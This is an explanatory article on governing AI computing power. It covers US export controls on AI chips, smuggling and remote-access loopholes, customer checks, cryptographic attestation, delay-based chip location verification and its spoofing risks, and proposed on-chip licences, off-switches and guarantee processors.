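# Controls on access to AI computing power through chips and customer accounts

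## What does it mean to tie computing power to a device or an account?

Controls on access to artificial intelligence (AI) computing power, or "compute", are rules that determine who may use the chips that run advanced AI, along with the technical means of enforcing those rules. Governments and researchers have proposed applying these controls to the chips themselves or to customers' accounts. A controlled chip would prove where it is, or stop working without a valid permission. Account controls would require companies that sell chips, or rent out time on them, to identify their customers and turn some of them away. Accounts matter because most AI developers do not own large numbers of chips. They rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, which is known as remote access.

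### Chips by the thousand

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for the arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a developer adjusts by running text, images or other data through them. This process, called training, consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does many of them at once. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers.

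A single chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One H100 at full speed would need over 3,000 years to perform that many. Twenty thousand would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain that speed for weeks. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) mention a cluster of that size, which Amazon's cloud business had then announced, and estimate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts.

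The chips in a cluster must constantly pass results to one another, so they sit close together, connected by very fast links, in a building with heavy cooling and its own power supply. Running a finished model, which is called inference, takes fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen for one copy. But popular models run in so many copies that inference takes up most AI compute.

Demand for computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used in notable training runs grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips.

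### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Building an AI system also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to control any of these. But data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can easily share copies. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

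Sastry and colleagues argue that compute differs in four ways. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity in use by one person is unavailable to anyone else. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs an industrial building, permits and tens of megawatts of power. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, few firms make it. When the paper appeared, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines (the tools that print circuits onto silicon) that only ASML of the Netherlands could supply, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. A rule that binds a handful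 of companies can therefore reach most advanced chips.

Detectability seems the weakest of these. An operator can put a cluster underground or inside an industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its machines compute. The whole case also weakens over time. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, which makes that capability harder to detect and to withhold. They reply that the most capable models of the day will still come from a few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling up continues to bring gains.

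### Export controls and two ways round them

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government permit, called a licence. The United States has applied one to AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the control by citing China's use of such technology for advanced weapons, military planning and human-rights abuses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

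Officials tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened them in one respect. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would judge exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition was that the recipient run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling licensed H200s to China by early December 2026.

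An export licence governs a shipment, but problems often start afterwards, when the chips can be moved again. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. According to the paper, neither exporters nor the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has gone abroad.

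A Chinese company can also use chips over the network while they stay in another country. Data centres in South-East Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers since the 2022 controls began. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. This is a projection reported at third hand, but even half that share would be a large gap in a policy that controls shipments. Chips that report their location don't prevent renting, because rented chips remain where their owner said they would be.

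In November 2026, BIS introduced a rule on rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the American rules' measure of chip power, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 such chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

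### Keys, signatures and attestation

A rule built into a chip relies on pairs of cryptographic keys, which are very long numbers. A computer generates a secret key and a matching public key. The holder keeps the secret key private but can share the public key freely, because working out the secret key from it would take impossibly long. To sign a message, the holder's computer combines the message and the secret key in a calculation and sends the result, called a digital signature, with the message. The signature doesn't hide the message, but it lets anyone with the public key check that the message was signed with the matching secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

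A manufacturer can place a secret key inside each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and keep a list of the matching public keys. The chip can then identify itself by attestation, a signed statement of which chip it is and what software it runs. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs a reply containing that number, its identity and a digital fingerprint of its software. The fresh number prevents someone from recording a reply and replaying it later from a different machine. If someone extracts the secret key, however, any computer can pose as that chip.

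The most important software here is firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. An owner who could replace the firmware with their own version could also remove any rule written into it. Secure boot is designed to prevent this. The chip stores the manufacturer's public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. At every start, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way.

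Security features of this kind are already in everyday use. The iPhone has a security module that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, CNAS notes, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. When such features are in AI hardware, the working paper calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning parts of a chip, or of the equipment attached to it, that report or limit its use. But Google is defending its own chips against outsiders, while an export control has to hold against the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. CNAS concedes that commercial designs are not typically meant to stop a well-funded attacker with such access.

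### Four powers over one data centre

A hypothetical case shows how control tied to a device differs from control tied to an account. A company called Selat Compute runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 of them to a software firm registered in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai. An outside authority might want to identify the chips or the customer, locate them, see what the chips compute, or stop them. These powers are listed roughly from least to most intrusive, but the order can vary because a precise address can reveal more than a count of operations.

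To identify the hardware, the authority requests an attestation from each of the 4,000 chips and compares the results with the export records. This confirms that they are the chips Selat bought, but doesn't show who rents them. In an account check, Selat asks the Singapore firm for its registration papers and the names of its owners, and traces its ownership to Shanghai. If Selat has secretly sold 500 chips, however, no customer's paperwork will show it.

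A chip can exchange timed messages with servers at known locations, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from them. Selat's account system can record a customer's address and where the customer logs in from, though the customer can disguise these. The authority has to rely on what Selat reports about where the chips are, or send an inspector.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced a real scheme that does part of this. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i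 neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. The program can read but not change anything. Attestation is available only for the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Selat's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Nvidia would have their operating data without the signed proof. Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it will verify location in an audit.

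Ways of monitoring what chips compute vary in how intrusive they are. A chip could sign a report of how many operations a job used without revealing the code or the data. Selat can learn a good deal without any new hardware, because providers already know how many chips a customer uses, of which type and for how long, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Heim and colleagues point out that chips serving a finished model need constant traffic with the outside world, while chips training a model typically draw on data stored nearby. If the Singapore firm keeps its 1,000 chips busy day and night for six weeks with hardly any outside traffic, Selat can guess that it is training a model. Finding out what the model is for would require looking at the customer's code and data, which is much more intrusive.

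Selat can stop the work by suspending the Singapore firm's account. This doesn't affect other customers, but the firm will look for another provider, and the control fails if Selat is in on the scheme and leaves the account open. The chip-based equivalent is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops. As long as nobody broke the lock on the chips, the licence would apply to Selat as well as its customers, and to whoever held the chips if someone smuggled them away. But a mistake by the authority issuing the licences could do more harm than a wrongly suspended account. If it withheld the licences for all 4,000 chips in error, every customer in the building would lose service, including those not under suspicion.

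### Who wants such controls, and over which machines

Export enforcers and their allies in Congress want to know where chips go so they can detect smuggling in time to act on it. Researchers worried about misuse want to identify anyone training a dangerous model and intervene before it does harm, because they think some harms would be too large to compensate for afterwards. A third group wants states that agree to limit AI by treaty to be able to check each other's compliance. Detecting smuggling requires little more than identifying and locating chips. The other two aims require some information about what the chips compute, and preventing misuse may also require a way to stop them. People who agree on tracking chips can therefore still disagree about what further controls to add.

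Most current proposals leave out gaming cards and personal computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing. Heim and colleagues argue that customer checks would put almost no privacy burden on consumers if they applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute.

Critics doubt that this limit would last, and some history supports them. The American controls of October 2022 made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, but a year later the revised rules required permission to export certain consumer graphics cards. CNAS explains that as chips and algorithms improve, the same dangerous capability requires less hardware, so a control aimed at that capability has to cover more hardware every year. CNAS takes this as a reason to build controls into data-centre chips, which would let officials target particular users and uses instead of widening a blanket ban.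 A sceptic can answer that the built-in controls would spread to smaller machines for the same reason.

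## How can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification is the closest to everyday use of the controls that could be built into a chip, and it may need no new hardware. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the available methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and recommended one based on delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

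### Timing a signed reply

The server that does the timing is called a landmark. It starts a clock and sends the chip a fresh random number, as in an ordinary attestation. When the chip's signed reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The number has to be unpredictable because an owner who could guess it could make the chip reply before the number arrived, and the chip would seem closer than it was.

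The measured time covers the journey out, the signing and the journey back. Call the total time t, the time spent on signing p, and the speed of the signal v. The signal was travelling for t − p and covered the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

This is a maximum, because the signal may have taken a roundabout route or waited in a queue. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip travel time adds 100 km to the maximum distance. If the landmark sets p, the time allowed for signing, at 3 ms and the owner finds a way to sign in 1 ms, the chip can seem 200 km closer than it is. It is safest to subtract only the shortest time that signing could possibly take, or nothing.

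It also matters whether the chip or the servers time the messages. A chip could time its messages to several servers and work out its position, which might be useful if the chip itself had to determine whether to run. But Scott Best of the chip company Rambus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, points out that the owner of a private data centre could set up fake Google servers beside the chip. The chip would then calculate that it was 5 ms from Google. Servers that sign their messages would prevent this.

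### Ruling out Shenzhen

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges one of the H100s that the hypothetical company Selat Compute runs in Johor, and measures a round-trip travel time of 8 ms. Half of 8 ms at 200 km per millisecond is 800 km, so the chip is within 800 km of Singapore. A circle of that radius includes Peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, but no part of mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal would need at least 26 ms to travel there and back through fibre.

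Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals faster than fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler with such a link could keep a chip farther away than a limit based on fibre would allow, so a cautious regulator would use the higher speed. The same 8 ms then puts the chip within 1,200 km of Singapore. The chip still cannot be in Shenzhen, because the shortest possible round trip there would take about 17 ms.

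A single landmark gives a distance but no direction. Suppose a landmark in Jakarta also challenges the chip and gets a reply in 11 ms, which puts the chip within 1,100 km at fibre speed. The chip must be where the two circles overlap. This rules out Kuala Lumpur, which is nearly 1,200 km from Jakarta, but leaves Johor, Singapore and much of Sumatra. More landmarks would shrink the overlap further. But showing that a chip is outside China takes only one fast reply to a landmark far enough from the border.

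IAPS works through a similar case using real network measurements. Messages take about 4.7 ms between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo, and about 24.2 ms between Osaka and Shanghai. IAPS treats these as one-way times and gets maximum distances of 933 km and 4,848 km. A chip within 933 km of Osaka can't be in China, but one within 4,848 km could be. A chip sold to a Tokyo company would therefore deserve an investigation if its replies took as long as those from Shanghai. Network tools usually report round-trip times, and if these figures are round trips, both distances should be halved, though the conclusions would stay the same.

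### Slow networks and false alarms

A chip's owner can delay a message by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but can't make it travel faster than light. A smuggler in Shenzhen therefore can't make a chip seem closer to Singapore than the speed of light allows. Adding delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be, until it includes places where the chip is not supposed to be. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer, the regulator treats the chip's location as unverified, whatever caused the delay.

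Many chips whose reported locations are true would also fail. Internet traffic often takes long detours because its route depends on the available cables and on commercial arrangements between networks. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. Delays can be much worse than that detour would cause. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At fibre speed, 356 ms gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow could come from anywhere.

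In experiments with real network times, IAPS found that calculations assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to clear chips fairly close to a landmark, perhaps in more than half of cases. If congestion is the cause, repeating the check helps because the regulator can use the fastest reply, but repetition doesn't help if the traffic always takes a detour. The remedy then is to put a landmark closer to the chip, preferably with a direct connection to the data centre's own fibre.

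A chip near a border has to reply very quickly to prove which side it is on. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about 1 ms. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, citing another outlet's account of work at Georgetown University. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

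### When regulators estimate instead

A regulator who wanted fewer false alarms or a more precise location could use the typical delay on each route instead of the physical minimum. Some recent methods that do this have a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed. But IAPS warns that academic work in this area mostly ignores the possibility that the owner is trying to cheat.

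One way to cheat is to lease dark fibre, spare cable capacity that carries only the customer's own traffic and so avoids the usual queues and detours. If the regulator decides that 3 ms is a normal reply time for a chip in Gdansk, a chip in Kaliningrad with a private line could reply within that time. IAPS estimates that leasing such a line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which would not deter anyone running a large smuggled cluster.

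Selective delays can also move a chip's estimated position. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, Gill and colleagues shifted apparent locations by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Smaller shifts were harder to detect.

An attacker can't defeat a strict limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum by using private fibre or adding delay, but can do so by hacking a landmark and making it report any time they choose. IAPS mentions research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. This is a reason to keep landmarks out of countries that have a motive to tamper with them, even though a landmark inside China would help to locate chips there.

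IAPS expects imperfect location checks to deter companies that fear being caught, but not to stop a government that is willing to spend heavily and doesn't mind discovery. The checks would still raise that government's costs and might occasionally expose a mistake. That seems about right to me for a measure that detects violations rather than preventing them.

### What a good reply proves

The signature shows where the signing key is, and the regulator has to assume the key is still inside the chip. If someone had extracted it, a cheap computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. A good reply also shows the chip's location only at the time of the check, since the owner can ship the chip elsewhere the next day.

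A smuggler may cut the chip off from outside networks so that it never replies. A missing reply is suspicious, but the chip may also be broken, in storage or behind a strict firewall. The regulator therefore needs to know which chips should be replying, so IAPS recommends a central register that lists each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. The register would also make false locations harder to maintain, because a smuggler would need chips declared fairly near the place where he meant to use them. Regulators could also watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which might mean that someone had moved it, or only that the data centre had changed its network connection.

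### Why not use GPS?

A GPS receiver calculates its position from signals that satellites broadcast, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. This is far more precise than timing messages over the internet. But the receiver relies on the signals that reach it, and a chip's owner can control those. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and one group of researchers built equipment for about $200 that can fake them. Another group, at the University of Texas at Austin, used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

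GPS also works poorly in data centres because the signals are too weak to get through the walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Armed forces have encrypted signals that commercial chips can't use. Receivers that resist fake signals typically need extra antennas or motion sensors, and an AI chip has little space for them.

Mobile phone networks offer another method. A device reports which masts it can detect and how strong their signals are, and a computer compares this with a map of the masts. The method also works with Wi-Fi transmitters. In cities the result is usually accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. But the chip would need an antenna, and someone would have to keep the map of transmitters up to date. IAPS also describes a demonstration in which a researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

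Chips can also monitor one another. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described to Semiconductor Engineering a technique in which neighbouring systems regularly exchange messages and detect if one of them leaves. This would reveal that someone had removed a few machines from a data centre, but not the data centre's address. It would not detect a smuggler who moved all the machines together.

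### The cost of a landmark network

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen landmark servers at most. A few would cover each region far from restricted countries, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers at the top of both ranges would cost $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with the estimate.

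A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It assumes 100 to 500 servers near major data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year. Even that is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Transformer also cites. But investigations would add to the cost if a large share of chips failed the check even though they are where their owners say they are.

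### From demonstrations to Nvidia's software

The basic technique works on existing chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 that used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks. This suggests that a regulator could rent much of the landmark network. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, where it has no reason to fake the results.

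In December 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating its own location feature. According to TRT World, the feature estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia described the wider product as optional software for managing data centres and stressed that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology.

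That product became Fleet Intelligence, the read-only monitoring program that Nvidia will now require neoclouds abroad to install. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026. According to the documentation published with its code (Nvidia, 2026), the program monitors the chips' power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, and how busy they are. It also monitors the server's processor, disks and network traffic, and records which drivers are installed. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. These records do not contain a customer's code or training data, but they could show that a thousand chips had been running at full capacity for six weeks.

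Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the program requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia does not offer it for Hopper chips, which the software can only monitor. This limit seems to come from Nvidia's service and not the hardware, because the H100, a Hopper chip, has already performed a signed location check in a demonstration.

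It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. The user guide describes "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country, but the customer creates the zones and assigns machines to them. New machines appear as unassigned. The guide describes no timed check against landmarks. A customer could presumably label a rack in Shenzhen as being in Johor, and a valid attestation would show only that its chips were genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Nvidia may have a timed check ready for export audits, but it has not described one.

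Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia has not given a total for comparison. If the figure is right, Nvidia can collect operating data from that many chips whose owners agreed to install the software. Nvidia has not published how many of them can produce an attestation, how many have passed a timed location check, or how often such a check wrongly fails an honest customer. No one appears to have published a large trial in which owners tried to fake their chips' locations.

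## How can a chip be made to refuse to run, and how well would the lock hold?

A location check can expose a smuggled chip, but the smuggler can keep using it. If the chip needed an operating licence, it would be useless to him once the licence ran out. Each licence would allow one chip a set amount of work. In offline licensing, the chip needs no network connection because the owner can fetch the licence on another computer and carry it over. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has planned a bill on this kind of licensing.

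### From application to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version. Suppose Selat Compute wants to run one of its 4,000 H100s in Johor. It sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email if need be. If the regulator approves, it creates a file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of work the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with its secret key and sends it to Selat, which loads it onto the chip.

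When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware comes from the manufacturer. The firmware then checks the licence's signature against the regulator's public key, which is built into the firmware. Without this check, Selat could write its own licences. The firmware also checks that the licence contains this chip's number, because otherwise one licence could run all 4,000 chips. Finally, it checks that the licence's serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so that Selat can't keep reusing the same one.

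If the licence passes, the firmware records the licence's serial number and adds its allowance to a counter, which runs down as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. Selat can store several licences in advance so that its customers' jobs don't stop whenever one runs out.

A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would last 29 days. To keep all 4,000 chips running at full speed, the regulator would have to issue about 345 licences a day. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would use up 100,000 licences.

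Petrie would count ticks of the chip's internal clock instead of operations. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ ticks, which would last 5.8 days on a chip whose clock ticks two billion times a second, however hard the chip is working. Every AI chip can count ticks, and most of them probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. But the regulator would learn how long the chip had been running, not how much arithmetic it had done.

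A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts a scheme that RAND, an American research institute, described in 2024, in which the chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Work that had taken 11.6 days would then take more than three years, and a smuggler with 2,400 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 24 licensed ones. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of a processor when the customer buys a licence.

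### What the firmware version needs

Petrie wanted a design that a manufacturer could deliver within a year as a firmware update. The chip must already have three hardware features. The first is secure boot. The second is rollback protection, a counter that can only go up and that holds the number of the oldest firmware version the chip may run. Without this counter, an owner could reinstall the last version that had no licence check. The third is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot alter, so the chip can record which licences it has used.

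Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes secure boot and rollback protection, and rollback protection implies that the chip has some secure memory. Petrie could not establish how much of it is free. The memory is probably a bank of tiny fuses, each of which the chip can blow only once, and perhaps only tens or hundreds remain unused. If every licence used one fuse and lasted 11.6 days, 100 fuses would last a little over three years. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer but give the regulator fewer chances to refuse one. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at every start and accept only a licence signed for that number. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but its owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

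In the minimal design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. This would inconvenience Selat after a power cut, but it would hurt a thief more, because he has to switch the chip off to move it. Spare licences stored with the chip would still work, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

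Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware lock would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the work should be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into gaming cards in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to detect what the chip is working on. Getting the update onto chips that Nvidia has already sold would be harder. An owner who expects the regulator to refuse a licence has no reason to install it. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty, but neither matters much to a smuggler. The lock would mostly restrict new chips and owners who want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer.

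### Thousands of small locks

The firmware design uses one check for the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of separate locks, called security blocks, across the circuits. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own counter, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. Each also performs a small but essential task, such as addition or routing data, and stops doing so when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

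The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A kill switch that depends on such a command would therefore be a poor defence against smuggling.

Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few, because smartcards and payment terminals need much extra circuitry to resist physical attack. Even at four times the size, 10,000 blocks would use only 2 per cent of the transistors. The time needed to design and manufacture a new chip seems a more serious drawback than the space.

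### Limiting how many chips work together

A licence for 10²¹ operations gives a chip the same allowance whether it works alone or with 20,000 others. Since only a large cluster can train a frontier model, some researchers would instead restrict the connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains RAND's version, the "fixed set". The manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod, where they exchange data at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside. The chips test for changes, such as an added chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they find one.

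One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, would limit traffic leaving a pod of a few dozen chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A single pod could still run a finished model, but training a frontier model would take more than one pod, and the pods would have to regularly combine the adjustments each had calculated. For a model of 100 billion numbers, each taking up two bytes, sending one full set of adjustments over a single connection at that limit would take 200 seconds. If the pods had to do this every few seconds, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

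But newer training methods combine results much less often. Ansari mentions one training run, INTELLECT-1, in which the machines combined results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-second wait would add less than a tenth to the training time. Startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether the methods will work for the most advanced models, but they have already weakened the case for building network limits into chips that will be in service for years.

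An attacker could also get around the pod's boundary more easily than by unlocking every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry the combined results from one pod to another. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a pod with a fixed set of chips would need a secure way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower a cap on the number of connections. This would make replacements easier, but an attacker could also try to raise the cap.

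### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a more ambitious idea. The original proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that there be no technically workable way to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that the authorities be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, broadened the idea to include devices that only report on their work.

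In this design, a second chip called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and encrypt and sign what comes out. Suppose Selat's Singapore customer trains a model on 1,000 chips. The guarantee processors count the operations, exchange signed totals and produce a statement that training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The regulator can verify the statement without seeing the customer's code, its data or the exact total.

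The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as by stopping a training run that exceeds a certain size without a licence. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the processor could block the chip unless its owner regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months.

Both chips sit in an enclosure with sensors. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this destructive response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

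The enclosure is difficult to build because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and exchanges huge amounts of data with its neighbours, so heat and cables have to get through the wall without leaving a way in for an attacker. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as unsolved and notes that there is little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest starting sooner by replacing the network card that links a server to the others with one that acts as the guarantee processor. Existing servers could take such a card, but an attacker could detach it from the AI chip more easily than they could a processor built into the same silicon.

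### Amount, cluster and kind of work

| Mechanism | Amount of computing | Size of cluster | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Yes, for each chip | No | No, if it counts clock ticks |
| Fixed set | No | Yes, up to the pod's boundary | No |
| FlexHEG | Yes, added up across chips | Yes | Partly |

A licence that counts clock ticks cannot distinguish a weather forecast from an AI training run. A chip could also count multiplications, memory transfers and traffic to other chips, and software could infer the kind of work from the pattern. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though they were not tested against users who disguised their work. Even at that accuracy, the classifiers would mislabel 50 jobs in every 1,000. A regulator who reads reports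 could tolerate that error rate, but a lock that acted on the label alone would stop a lot of legitimate work.

FlexHEG comes closest to telling one kind of work from another because its guarantee processor has access to the computation. The processor could check that a developer had used a particular dataset or run a required safety test, but it cannot detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. The processor also cannot account for work done on chips that lack a guarantee processor.

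### The 2026 readiness ratings

In April 2026, Ansari, of the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of governing computing hardware on a four-point scale. No on-chip lock received the top rating, "currently deployable", which went to measures such as inspecting data centres and suspending cloud accounts. Licences that build on security features already on sale were rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Hardened licences, off-switches, on-chip counters of operations and FlexHEG were all rated "require R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Network limits built into chips were rated "speculative".

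The reasons for these ratings vary in strength. For on-chip counters, Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist, but notes that the H100 already counts operations, memory transfers and power use. The missing part is a counter that the chip's owner cannot falsify. The low rating is therefore weak evidence about whether a cooperative company could report its usage today.

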